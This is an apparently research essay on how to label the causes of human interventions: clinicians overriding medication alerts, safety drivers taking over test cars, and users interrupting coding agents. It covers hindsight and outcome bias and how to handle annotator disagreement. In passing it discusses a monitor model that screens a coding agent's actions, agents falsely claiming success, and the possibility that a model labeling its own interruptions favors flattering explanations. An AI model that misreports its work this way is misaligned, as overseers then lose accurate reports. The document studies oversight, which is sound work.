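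*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) tests a label for overrides caused by an error in the automated system. Clinicians in a hospital's intensive care units could give "inaccurate warning" as their reason for overriding a medication alert, and did so for 268 of 26,501 overrides. Two reviewers checked the 93 that concerned allergies, doses or drug interactions, and judged that the clinician had been right to override in 61 (66%). The share varied greatly by type of warning. It was 40 of 48 for allergies, 21 of 30 for doses and none of 15 for drug interactions.

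The allergy cases show why a label like this is useful. In one, the patient had a recorded allergy to heparin, and the software warned about a different drug because both contained salt water. But in 30 of the 40 justified allergy overrides, the patient had tolerated the drug before. The hospital's system had a separate reason for that, "patient tolerated before", although the options varied by type of warning. So a clinician can be right to ignore a warning and still choose a less precise label than the list offers.

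The 15 interaction cases probably reflect a disagreement about what "inaccurate" means. The reviewers considered an override inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at risk, however rare the harm. By that standard, hardly any interaction warning is inaccurate. The clinicians may have meant that the warning didn't matter because intensive care patients are closely monitored. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed factors the clinicians considered, and that an interview could have identified them. Without interviews, we can't say how many of the 15 overrides came from misjudging the risk and how many from using "inaccurate" differently from the reviewers.

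### What outside reviewers are good at

The reviewers in these studies agreed closely with one another. Kappa was 0.84 in the study by Slight and colleagues, based on 80 of the charts, and 0.87 for the "inaccurate warning" overrides. It was 0.93 in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, where reviewers judged 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys. These results are not fully independent, because all three studies come from the same circle of Boston researchers and the same physician was a reviewer in two of them. The reviewers also used written criteria to judge whether an override was justified or whether the clinician had followed through, rather than labeling the clinicians' reasons.

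Outside reviewers can apply one standard to everybody, and they have no decision of their own to defend. A safety driver who expects criticism for unnecessary takeovers has an incentive to remember a hazard even if there was none. Reviewers can also use information the overseer never had. A clinician who promises to monitor a patient doesn't know that they will forget, but a reviewer can later see from the chart that no monitoring was done. A driver knows that the car didn't slow down, but finding out whether it failed to detect the vehicle ahead requires the car's internal data. An engineer with those data is therefore usually better than the driver at labeling the root cause.

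When labelers who rely on the record mislabel an intervention, they typically attribute it to something the record shows, such as the shrinking gap in the braking clip. They can't easily recognize the mistake themselves because nothing in the record contradicts it.

Companies can record some of what the overseer knows before a reviewer sees the case. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers use a coding agent on 33 real problems and asked them to think aloud. The researchers labeled the video, audio and screen recordings. Two of the researchers agreed almost perfectly on the labels, with kappas of 0.92 for what the developers did and 0.89 for what the developers and the agent communicated.

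These figures come from a single session, and the second researcher received the recording already divided into segments, with only the labels hidden. The categories describe visible actions and messages, such as stopping the agent or giving it a file, which are much easier to identify than causes. So the kappas don't show that thinking aloud makes cause labels reliable. Thinking aloud does give reviewers some evidence of what the developer was attending to, and it is recorded during the work, when Ericsson and Simon would expect such evidence to be best. But doing it all day would be tiring and might change how developers work, so a company could ask for it in a sample of sessions.

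### Models that label at scale

A reviewer who spent one minute on each of 500,000 interventions would need more than four years of full-time work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) presents reasons for that many interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude, the model behind the agent, analyzed each interruption together with the surrounding session and grouped similar reasons. Staff then merged some closely related groups and edited their names. The published reasons why people interrupted Claude are:

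- to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%)
- Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%)
- they had received enough help to continue on their own (7%)
- they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing (7%)
- to change the requirements (5%)

These five shares add up to 68%, and Anthropic notes that the list isn't exhaustive. The remaining 32%, about 160,000 interruptions, could belong to many small groups, or Claude might not have been able to infer the reason. If Claude couldn't infer the reason for most of them, the five shares describe only the interruptions that were easiest to understand.

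Anthropic also had Claude explain 500,000 cases in which it had stopped by itself, for example to ask a question. The five reasons listed for those cases add up to 92%. One likely explanation for the difference from human interruptions is that Claude's question is recorded in the session, while a person can press a key and type nothing. Another possible explanation is that people have more varied reasons for stopping an agent than the agent has for stopping itself.

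The categories are hard to act on because they combine different problems. One groups people who add missing context, and may be making up for a vague request, with people who correct Claude's mistakes. "Slow, hanging or excessive" covers both technical faults and agents that do too much. An engineer would need to separate these problems before deciding what to change.

Some labels also describe a state of mind. A person who stops the agent and leaves may have received enough help or may have given up on it, and both can look the same in a log. Claude was explaining why people had interrupted Claude, so it might favor the more flattering explanation, that they had received enough help. It might also be more inclined to conclude that the user had left something out than that it had made a mistake. Anthropic doesn't report testing these labels for such a bias, so it is only a possibility. Having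 another company's model label a sample would be only a partial test, because two models often disagree about causes anyway, as they did in Tang and colleagues' study.

Anthropic's staff couldn't read the sessions for privacy reasons. A model can label conversations that no employee may open, which is a reason to use one, but it also meant that nobody could check the labels against the sessions. Anthropic validated its classifications on internal data where possible. It describes one such check, which used different data and tested a different label, whether a person was involved in an agent's action. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none.

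Errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out in a larger sample. With 500,000 interruptions, the sampling margin of error on the 32% is about 0.13 percentage points, but that assumes every label is correct. For comparison, Tang and colleagues' model agreed with the researchers' final label in 72% of episodes.

Accurate labels would help explain one of Anthropic's main findings. Experienced users let Claude Code work without approving each action more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and mentions that experienced users may also be giving the agent harder tasks. The monitoring interpretation would be stronger if most of their interruptions corrected mistakes, and weaker if most came from impatience with a slow agent. The published reasons for interruptions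 aren't broken down by experience, so it isn't clear which is the case.

### Combining the three

The best annotator depends on what is being labeled. The overseer is usually best for labeling the trigger, provided that someone asks them soon afterward what they noticed. A reviewer with the recording and the system's internal data is best for labeling the visible scene and the fault in the system. A model is useful when there are too many events for people to read, but its labels need a check that doesn't rely on the same log.

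That check could take fairly little work. If Claude Code asked one in every 500 people who interrupted it, "What made you stop?", a set of 500,000 interruptions would produce up to 1,000 answers. That is enough to estimate a share of around 32% to within 3 percentage points, if everyone replied. Many wouldn't, and those who did might be more annoyed than the rest. But the company could automatically compare each answer with the model's label for the same interruption, without staff reading the session. It would then learn how often people labeled as having "received enough help" had actually given up.

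In the test car, the driver's few spoken words would be logged with the video. Reviewers could label the visible scene before hearing them, so that the driver's account doesn't influence what they see. A model could then search thousands of clips for those in which the driver mentions something the reviewer didn't find. Some of these will be mistakes by the driver, some will be oversights by the reviewer, and the rest will be cases like the child at the kerb, which neither the reviewer nor the model could have found without the driver.

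## How does knowing the outcome change the label?

A reviewer who watches a whole recording sees how the event ended. Wang and Zhou's driving clips, for example, include about ten seconds after the takeover. This footage can improve a label, because the ending is evidence about the cause, but it can also distort the label in two ways.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable once we know it happened. Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when they made it. Suppose a safety driver lets the test car pass a parked truck, and a cyclist comes out from behind the truck and hits the car. A reviewer who says anyone could have seen it coming is probably showing hindsight bias. Another reviewer might show outcome bias by accepting that the risk had been tiny but still calling the decision bad because the cyclist broke an arm.

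Hindsight bias makes reviewers too ready to write "overseer missed an obvious hazard", since the hazard may have become obvious only afterwards, while outcome bias affects labels that grade the overseer, such as "unnecessary takeover" or "overseer error".

### What hindsight does to a judgment

*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) divides hindsight bias into three parts that can occur separately: distorted memory, where people remember their earlier judgment as closer to the outcome than it was; a sense of inevitability, the feeling that the outcome had to happen; and a sense of foreseeability, the belief that one knew it would happen. After the collision with the cyclist, the driver might wrongly remember having been nervous about the truck. A reviewer might feel that a collision was bound to happen on such a narrow street,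 or that they would have seen it coming.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports the classic experiments. Students read a description of about 150 words, for example of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and a list of four possible outcomes. Some students read only this. The others also read a final sentence that gave one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Fischhoff varied which outcome they were given, so most of these reports were false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the description.

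In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than students who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For instance, students who had read no ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while students who believed the British had won gave it 57.2%.

The students also rated how relevant each statement in the description was. These ratings matter more for cause labels because annotators often have to point to the evidence behind a label. One statement was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78, compared with 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those given no ending. Annotators would probably choose different evidence depending on the ending.

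Telling people to disregard the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know. Students asked to guess the answers of people who hadn't been told the outcome overshot by 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8-point difference.

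FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment on ignoring the ending with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, while studies from 2024 and 2025 found none. A much larger literature supports the bias in general, but the effect is probably less uniform than the 24 out of 24 figure would imply.

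Learning an outcome can also make it seem less foreseeable, even when people misremember their earlier expectations as closer to it. Groß and Bayen had 91 people listen to 16 short everyday scenarios without their endings and rate how foreseeable and how inevitable the ending was. The participants then heard the scenarios with the endings and rated them again. On a 100-point scale, foreseeability fell by 12.6 points and inevitability by 8.5, and both fell further after bad endings than after good ones. Yet when participants recalled what they had originally expected, their answers moved 7.2 points toward the ending.

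One likely reason for the reversal is that the scenarios didn't explain their endings. An event feels inevitable mainly when people can see a plausible cause. Recordings of interventions usually contain something that looks like a cause, such as a shrinking gap to the vehicle ahead, so I expect outside reviewers to show the usual hindsight bias. The driver in the cyclist case might instead see the accident as unforeseeable, because then nobody would be to blame. Groß and Bayen found only partial support for such a protective motive, though their participants were imagining events and had no real blame to avoid.

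### The same decision with different endings

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told participants the exact risks to isolate outcome bias. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Each rated it twice, once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one, with many other cases in between. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

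The risk was 8% in both versions, so a changed view of the probabilities can't easily explain the difference. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count, and seven said it should not. Four of the eight believed they had ignored it, but each of the four had, on average, rated the successes higher.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending for a given decision. The ending had a large effect on how people rated the decision, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said that outcomes should not matter.

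Experts do this too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, collected 21 cases in which a patient was harmed under anesthesia. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then divided the cases at random among 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge without knowing the purpose of the study.

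In 15 of the 21 pairs, the reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. Caplan and colleagues did not tell the reviewers how likely each injury had been, so both biases could have contributed. Some of the shift may have been reasonable, if the reviewers took a permanent injury as a sign of a mistake that the case summary left out.

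These studies are about how good a decision was, while a cause label gives the reason something happened. A small study of psychiatric cases, *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias in the Process* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to the question of cause. In focus groups, doctors from northwest England and north Wales discussed a real case and how to manage its risks. Halfway through, the researchers revealed that the patient had died by suicide, had killed someone, or had not been involved in any incident.

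The doctors still favored the same plans, but they changed their account of the case and began to build stories to explain the ending. The groups that learned of a homicide pointed to passages about risk to others that they had given less attention before. This fits Fischhoff's relevance ratings. It also suggests that a company can't rule out bias by checking whether reviewers would still make the same decision, because the bias may appear only in their reasons. The results are preliminary and come from a sample of ten.

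### The harm that never happened

Caplan's reviewers always had an injury to look at. Reviewers of interventions often see only that someone stepped in and no harm followed, because a successful intervention prevents the harm that would have justified it.

We can imagine three endings to the same recording of the safety driver who brakes behind the van after seeing a child at the kerb.

- Quiet ending: the child stays on the kerb. The clip shows a car slowing down for no clear reason and driving on. Reviewers will probably call the takeover needless, or settle on something harmless such as the stop sign up the street.
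- Near miss: the child runs into the road just after the driver brakes, and the car stops a meter away. The child is now in the clip, and reviewers will praise the driver. They will probably say that the driver braked because a child ran out.
- Collision: the child stays on the kerb, and the car behind runs into the back of the test car. Reviewers see a driver who braked for nothing and caused an accident, and may choose "overseer error".

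The driver saw and did the same thing each time, so the trigger is "child at the kerb" in all three cases. Reviewers come closest to this label after the near miss, because the ending reveals the hidden cue. Even then they get the trigger slightly wrong, since the child was standing still, not running, when the driver braked. An engineer might conclude from this mistake that the car has to react faster to running children, when it needs a view of the kerb.

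Judging interventions by their outcomes is particularly unfair to overseers who step in early. Their recordings tend to show little going wrong, so they look nervous, while overseers who wait too long have more near misses and look heroic for preventing accidents.

There seems to be no experiment that shows reviewers the same intervention with different outcomes, so the effect on labels has to be inferred from the medical studies. In the study by Hadjioannou and colleagues, doctors who did not yet know the outcome saw grounds for assertive management and hospital admission. Those who then learned that nothing had happened came to see the original management plan far more favorably. If that plan was milder than the one they had wanted, knowing the outcome made intervention seem less necessary to them.

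### How much should the ending count?

The outcome can be evidence of the cause, so annotators shouldn't always ignore it. For example, near misses are more likely when a car's sensors are failing, so a near miss is evidence that the sensors were failing. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence.

Suppose the system was failing in 30 of every 100 takeovers, and that a near miss follows 30% of those takeovers but only 10% of the others. Then 9 of the 30 takeovers with a failing system lead to a near miss, as do 7 of the other 70. When a reviewer sees a near miss, the probability that the system was failing is therefore 9/16, or about 0.56, up from 0.30 without knowing the outcome.

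The same calculation in terms of odds is:

odds after the ending = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Before the reviewer sees the ending, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 1.29, which is again a probability of 0.56. A reviewer who moves from 0.3 to 0.56 after watching a near miss is therefore reasoning correctly. Moving to 0.8 would mean treating a near miss as more than nine times as likely under a failing system as under a working one, so only the part of the shift above 0.56 is bias.

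A quiet ending should change the label much less than a near miss does. In the same example, 21 of the 30 takeovers with a failing system end quietly, as do 63 of the other 70, so a quiet ending lowers the probability that the system was failing from 0.3 to 21/84, or 0.25. If near misses are ten times rarer, following 3% and 1% of takeovers, the probability stays at almost 0.3. The absence of harm is weak evidence that a takeover was needless when harm is rare anyway, and weaker still when the driver braked early enough to prevent it. So a reviewer who is sure that a quiet takeover was needless makes a bigger error than one who gives a near miss somewhat too much weight.

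In practice, the company would have to estimate the prior (0.3 here) and the ratio (3 here) from takeovers where engineers had established the system's state from its internal data, ideally without knowing how the takeover ended. The answer is fairly sensitive to the ratio: the near miss gives 0.46 with a ratio of 2 and 0.68 with a ratio of 5. Still, a rough range is enough to show that a reviewer who reaches 0.95 has gone too high.

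Fischhoff accepts that people can learn from outcomes. If a judge knows of four wars just like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won, a Gurkha victory in a fifth is a good reason to expect such victories a little more often. On average, his participants' estimates shifted as if the report of an outcome had a likelihood ratio of about 2, which is not large. The clearer mistake was that the report still influenced their answers when he asked what they would have said without it.

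Baron and Hershey note that when reviewers don't know what the decision maker knew, a bad outcome is a fair clue that something was wrong with the decision. Their experiments removed this reason for relying on the outcome by giving participants all the relevant information. Reviewers of interventions rarely have all of it, so the outcome is legitimate evidence for them more often than it was in the laboratory.

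Whether to use the ending thus depends on the question the label answers:

| Question | What the annotator should use |
|---|---|
| What prompted the overseer? | The record up to the intervention and the overseer's own account. Later footage can help only by revealing something that was already there |
| Could the overseer have foreseen the problem? Was stepping in reasonable? | Only what the overseer could know at the time |
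| What was the root cause? | The full record, including the ending, and the system's internal data |

The last two rows can lead to very different answers about the same event. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. The runs became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible failure came around step 16. Monitors that had only the record so far detected 3.7% to 8.7% of the failures before it was too late. An annotator with the whole record can correctly label step 7 as the root cause, but adding that a person watching the run should have stepped in there would be hindsight bias.

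### A monitor that learns from hindsight

Zhao and colleagues deliberately use a run's ending when labeling its actions. They built HiSentinel, a small language model that checks each action a coding agent proposes before the agent carries it out. HiSentinel can allow the action, send the agent back with advice, or pause the run to ask a person. Training it required thousands of actions labeled with the right response.

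GPT-5.5 supplied most of those labels. For each action, it received the task, the history, the proposed action and the recorded continuation, meaning what the agent did next and the result. It was asked to judge whether stepping in would have made the agent more likely to finish the task. Human reviewers, who also saw the continuation, then rejected 570 of the 2,252 proposed interventions (25.3%). The most common reasons were that the agent could recover from the mistake, that it was already fixing the mistake, and that GPT-5.5 had placed a pause before the agent needed outside information.

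The auditors focused on proposed interventions, so they were less likely to catch harmful actions that GPT-5.5 had allowed. They also knew the ending, so the audit couldn't remove its influence on the labels. The ending affected which examples were selected too. In failed runs, Zhao and colleagues prioritized points where an error began to spread or where an intervention could have prevented a false claim of success. They describe each label as "a hindsight-informed judgment rather than a measured difference" because a log shows only one continuation, and a run that failed after a questionable action might have failed anyway.

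Hindsight is reasonable here because the labels are meant to mark actions that endanger the task. That is closer to identifying the root cause than to judging what an overseer could have known. When HiSentinel is in use, its input covers only the past, so it can learn only warnings that have some basis in the past.

It's less clear how much the hindsight helped. With HiSentinel, one coding agent solved 22 of 50 test tasks instead of 15. With a version trained using a teacher model without access to the continuation, it solved 18. But it also solved 18 when Zhao and colleagues ran the full version with only a technical shortcut added, which reuses earlier computation, so a difference of four tasks could be noise. The full version matched the dataset's own labels better, but those labels come from the same hindsight procedure.

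By contrast, Zhao and colleagues hid the continuation when they assessed HiSentinel's own interventions. They judged each intervention only from the task, the proposed action and the preceding history, because a lucky continuation could make poor advice look good. They rated 109 of 242 interventions as beneficial, 106 as neutral and 27 as harmful. In a separate count, the agent solved eight tasks only with HiSentinel and one only without it. Most of the interventions rated beneficial evidently did not decide whether the task succeeded, so a reviewer judging by the final result would have credited few of them.

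### Simulating what would have happened

Results with and without HiSentinel can be compared because a coding task can be run again. Rerunning a task without the intervention is the most direct answer to the problem of the missing harm, since it shows how the task could have ended. But a single rerun is weak evidence, because agents behave somewhat differently each time, and even reusing earlier computation changed the result of several tasks. Rerunning the task several times from the point of a particular intervention and counting the failures gives better evidence of whether that intervention was needed.

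Car companies can't replay a drive without the human's intervention, so they simulate it. Waymo did this in a 2020 paper on its safety record in the Phoenix area, which covered 6.1 million miles of automated driving, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. When the operator had taken over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise and counted any contact the simulation predicted. The paper lists 47 contacts with other road users or objects, of which 18 really happened and 29 happened only in simulation, so anyone who looked only at real outcomes would have missed more than half.

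A simulation depends on what the car recorded and on assumptions about how other people would have behaved. In the braking example, the car has no record of the child, so the simulated car would drive past the van without incident, which would seem to confirm that the takeover was needless. California's rules avoid part of this problem, since a company must report a system failure even if a simulation suggests the car would have been safe.

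Learning the result of a simulation can also bias a reviewer. Baron and Hershey tested this kind of bias with gambles. In one example, a man chooses $200 over an 80% chance of $300, then learns what the gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, although the odds were the same. On average across such cases, learning the result of the option not taken moved the ratings about half as much as learning the result of the option taken. A company should therefore use simulations to estimate whether harm would have followed, but keep the results from reviewers who are judging whether the driver acted reasonably.

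### Cutting the record before the ending

The simplest remedy is outcome-blind review, in which the annotator labels a record that stops before the outcome is visible. For Wang and Zhou's clips, this would mean showing only the first half.

The best evidence for hiding the outcome from labelers is indirect. People who try to ignore an outcome they know mostly fail, as Fischhoff's students did, so it has to be hidden from them. Motavalli and Nestel (2016), in *Complexity in simulation-based education*, a review of hindsight bias in the training of clinicians, recommend stopping a simulated emergency before the patient deteriorates, but they cite no test of this proposal. They also report that simply knowing about the bias has not been shown to reduce it, so a warning in the codebook would probably do little.

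Language models also have trouble ignoring what they know when told to. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions about events already covered in their training data, and told them to disregard anything after a certain date. The models kept an advantage on these questions, even when their written reasoning seemed to use only earlier information. A model that labels interventions should therefore receive a log without the ending, though it may still know the ending if the event was in the news.

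More elaborate prompts are not a dependable substitute. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether models judge better when they give five weighted estimates instead of one. The 45 preregistered tests covered several kinds of bias, including hindsight. Eleven confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, but only one effect was large enough to matter by the study's own standard, and it was harmful. In that case, a model became less certain that an event had happened after being told in the prompt that it had.

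A company could still use part of Jhang's design to measure hindsight bias in its own model. Jhang asks for the probability of an event without giving the outcome, then with the outcome, and then with the outcome plus an instruction to ignore it. The company could ask its model for the probability that a system was failing in the same three ways, and compare the shift in its answers with what Bayes' rule allows.

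Cutting the record has two drawbacks. It removes evidence, such as the child who appears only in the near miss. The reviewer also still knows that somebody intervened, which suggests there was something to react to. The company can hide whether the driver intervened by mixing in clips, cut at a similar point, from moments when the driver did nothing.

### Labeling once before and once after

In a two-pass review, the annotator labels the shortened record first, then sees the rest and labels the full record. The second label can use the evidence in the ending, and comparing the two labels shows what the ending changed. Hadjioannou and colleagues ran their focus groups this way, and they needed the first half of the discussion to know that the doctors stressed different passages in the second.

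The annotator should write down the first label and not be able to edit it, because participants in Groß and Bayen's study misremembered their expectations after only 10 to 15 minutes. The number of cases also matters. Kaida and Kaida (2023), in *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias*, asked 63 people either 20 or 50 factual questions, taught them the correct answers, and a few hours later asked them to recall their original answers. On the 20 questions both groups answered, the memories of the 50-question group were more distorted. Recalling facts isn't the same as labeling clips, but written labels and small batches take little effort.

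Committing to a first label may also reduce outcome bias. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, the students judged the same decision with both endings, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer and colleagues, whose participants saw only one ending, found a larger effect. The samples and effect calculations differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. An annotator who sees the child run out in the second half should still change the label for the trigger.

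The two passes should therefore ask different questions. The first can cover what was visible and whether intervening was reasonable. The second can cover the root cause, and can add a corrected trigger if the outcome reveals something that was already present. An analyst can then compare how much the labels changed after near misses and after uneventful outcomes.

A model can do the two passes in separate sessions, so it won't see its first answer during the second. But some of its labels would change even without new information, as they did when Tang and colleagues had a model label the same logs twice. To measure the effect of knowing the ending, the company also has to run the first pass twice and subtract the number of labels that change between those two runs.

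The overseer can't do a first pass blind to the outcome, because they were there when it happened. The only substitute is what they said beforehand. If a safety driver says "child, right side" while braking, they don't yet know whether the child will run out, so the outcome can't have influenced their words.

### Arguing for another ending

Motavalli and Nestel conclude that the only strategy that has consistently reduced hindsight bias in experiments is having people explain how things could have turned out differently. A reviewer of the near miss would explain how the same situation could have ended without incident, perhaps because the child was only waiting for a friend. Motavalli and Nestel advise asking for at most two or three explanations, because people who struggle to think of a fourth or fifth may take the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome was inevitable, which can increase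 the bias.

This evidence comes from other settings, and Motavalli and Nestel found no studies specifically on hindsight bias in clinical simulations. The remedy also targets the sense that the outcome was inevitable, so it may do less against outcome bias, which appears even when people know the exact risks.

Asking reviewers how else the event could have ended is probably most useful when they work from video, which is how outside reviewers usually label takeovers. According to Motavalli and Nestel, watching a recording can increase hindsight bias, because the events lead so smoothly to the ending that it feels easy to explain. Pausing the clip at the moment of braking to ask the question interrupts that smooth sequence.

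If an event ended without harm, the reviewer would have to explain how it could have ended in harm. For the clip of the van, they might write that someone could have stepped out from behind it, or that the van could have braked suddenly. The driver saw neither, and the reviewer has no evidence for either. But imagining these possibilities gives the reviewer a reason to write "cannot determine" instead of "needless".

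## What should be done when annotators disagree?

Annotators may label the same takeover differently even when nobody has shown them how it ended. The right response depends on why they differ, and there are three common reasons:

- **Careless labeling.** An annotator overlooks something in the record or picks the wrong entry from a menu.
- **An unclear codebook.** Each annotator is consistent, but they read a definition differently.
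- **An event that supports more than one answer.** The record contains good evidence for two causes, or too little for any.

Training helps with carelessness and a better rule helps with an unclear definition, but neither settles the label for an event that has two correct answers. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention and calls other differences "variation", because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right.

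### Reading a confusion table

A confusion table counts how often each label from one annotator coincides with each label from the other. In this invented example, reviewers A and B label the same 200 takeovers, and each reviewer assigns one cause to each takeover.

| | B: cut-in | B: short gap | B: sensor fault | B: planning fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cut-in | 41 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| A: short gap | 8 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
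| A: sensor fault | 1 | 0 | 34 | 2 |
| A: planning fault | 0 | 1 | 22 | 43 |

The two annotators agree on 155 of 200 takeovers, or 77.5%. Of the 45 disagreements, 24 are between "sensor fault" and "planning fault", and annotator A chose "planning fault" in 22 of those. This imbalance suggests that the two read a definition differently. Perhaps the car detected another vehicle late and then braked late, and the codebook doesn't specify which of these counts as the cause. A rule that settled all 24 would raise agreement to 89.5%.

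The 17 disagreements between "cut-in" and "short gap" split about equally in both directions, so neither reviewer favors one label. The reviewers probably disagree because a car that cuts in usually leaves a short gap, so both labels fit. Letting them give both labels would work better here than a tie-break rule. The last four disagreements show no clear pattern, which is typical of slips.

These patterns are only clues, because a vague definition can also produce disagreements in both directions. Someone has to read a sample of events from each large cell of the table. Having the reviewers relabel some events a few weeks later also helps distinguish slips, which probably won't recur, from different readings of the codebook, which will. Cases where both reviewers made the same mistake don't show up in the table, since they count as agreement.

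Disagreements often cluster around particular judgments. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers labeled 32 records of AI agents that fix software through its visual interface. They always agreed on whether the agent had seen the relevant behavior on screen, but less often on how it interpreted and diagnosed the problem. Many of the disagreements were between "not observed" and "unknown". A codebook can reduce these with a rule for how complete a record must be before an annotator may conclude that something didn't happen.

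### Retraining and rewriting the codebook

Retraining one careless annotator takes little work, but changing a definition takes more because the annotators have to go back over events they labeled under the old definition. They also need new events to test the change, since they have already discussed the old ones. For the same reason, *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which had two outside coders classify texts, leaves the practice texts out of its main agreement figure.

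A more detailed codebook can also hide disagreement without improving the labels. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, call this "perfuming" the agreement scores. They cite relation-labeling guidelines that told annotators to assume geographic relations are static. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving the nation's capital counted as saying she was located there. Annotators who follow the rule will agree, but many readers would say the label is wrong.

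In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) labeled how 60 language models respond when a user pressures them to give in, using a codebook that both people and models applied. Parikh rejected a third revision of the codebook because it raised agreement among the models but didn't bring their labels closer to any person's independent labels. A company could likewise compare labels made under a new rule with what drivers said, and keep the rule only if the match improves.

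### Discussing until everyone agrees

Discussion is an effective way to correct misreadings. In *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, raters assessing research literature agreed on 45% of their judgments before discussion and 88% afterwards. Much of the gain came from correcting raters' misunderstandings of the texts, and the study reports that real disagreements remained.

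But people may also give way to whoever is most senior or most persistent. One can test for this by having two groups discuss the same cases separately. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* summarizes such comparisons among reviewers of scientific papers. Discussion raised agreement within each group, but agreement between groups didn't improve and often fell. Similarly, when pairs of physicians judged whether medical care had harmed a patient, discussion brought the two members of a pair closer together but hardly improved agreement between pairs. So high agreement after discussion may only hold within that group.

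Discussion takes everyone's time, and the final labels don't show the original split. The three annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* discussed failed agent runs until they all accepted one answer, so the final labels don't show whether they had agreed immediately or only after a long discussion. Companies that use discussion should have each annotator write down a label and a reason beforehand, and keep both.

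### Giving the decision to a senior adjudicator

An adjudicator rules only on the disputed events, which takes less time than group discussion but makes one person's view the standard. Parikh and two assistants labeled the same 50 conversations, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46. After Parikh ruled on the differences in all three sets of labels, alpha was 0.79, which Parikh says "largely measures the consistency of one person's rulings".

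The rulings may still have been good. For the two codes that gained the most labels in adjudication, Parikh's revised labels agreed much better with those of an assistant who had never seen the models' labels. Kappa rose from 0.33 to 0.83 for one code and from 0.26 to 0.80 for the other.

Sending only some cases to an adjudicator can also bias the results. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, reviewers discussed every death that seemed at all avoidable with an expert. This could correct deaths wrongly judged avoidable, but not avoidable deaths that a reviewer had missed. If a senior engineer checks only the takeovers labeled "system failure", the number with that label can likewise fall but not rise.

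An adjudicator may also favor labels that are already in place. In *CUA-SWE*, adjudication of 110 differences changed the first reviewer's label in 17. That reviewer may have been right more often, but hiding who gave which label would have made the result easier to interpret.

*Benchmark Contamination* sets good conditions for the adjudicator, who doesn't label anything, starts only after the team has saved the agreement figures, and takes the disputes in random order without seeing running totals. The team also publishes the results under each annotator's own labels. In the invented table, planning faults account for 33% of takeovers under A's labels and 23% under B's, a difference an engineer would want to know about before rebuilding the planner.

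### Taking a majority vote

Majority voting needs at least three labels per event. If three annotators each choose correctly between two causes 70% of the time, and err independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Tripling the labeling work therefore raises accuracy by about eight percentage points. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes voting as a strong baseline compared with more complicated methods, but warns that it can suppress valid minority views.

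Voting also hides how close the result was. *ReCast* (2026) used three language models to find the step at which each of 1,496 agent runs went wrong. All valid answers agreed in 766 runs, two of three agreed in 346, and the other 384 went to manual review. If the final data include only the winning step, readers can't tell a two-to-one result from a unanimous one.

### Estimating each annotator's errors

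A vote gives every annotator equal weight. It would be better to give more weight to accurate annotators, but measuring accuracy seems to require knowing the true causes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for errors in patient records. Their method estimates the true answers and the annotators' errors together:

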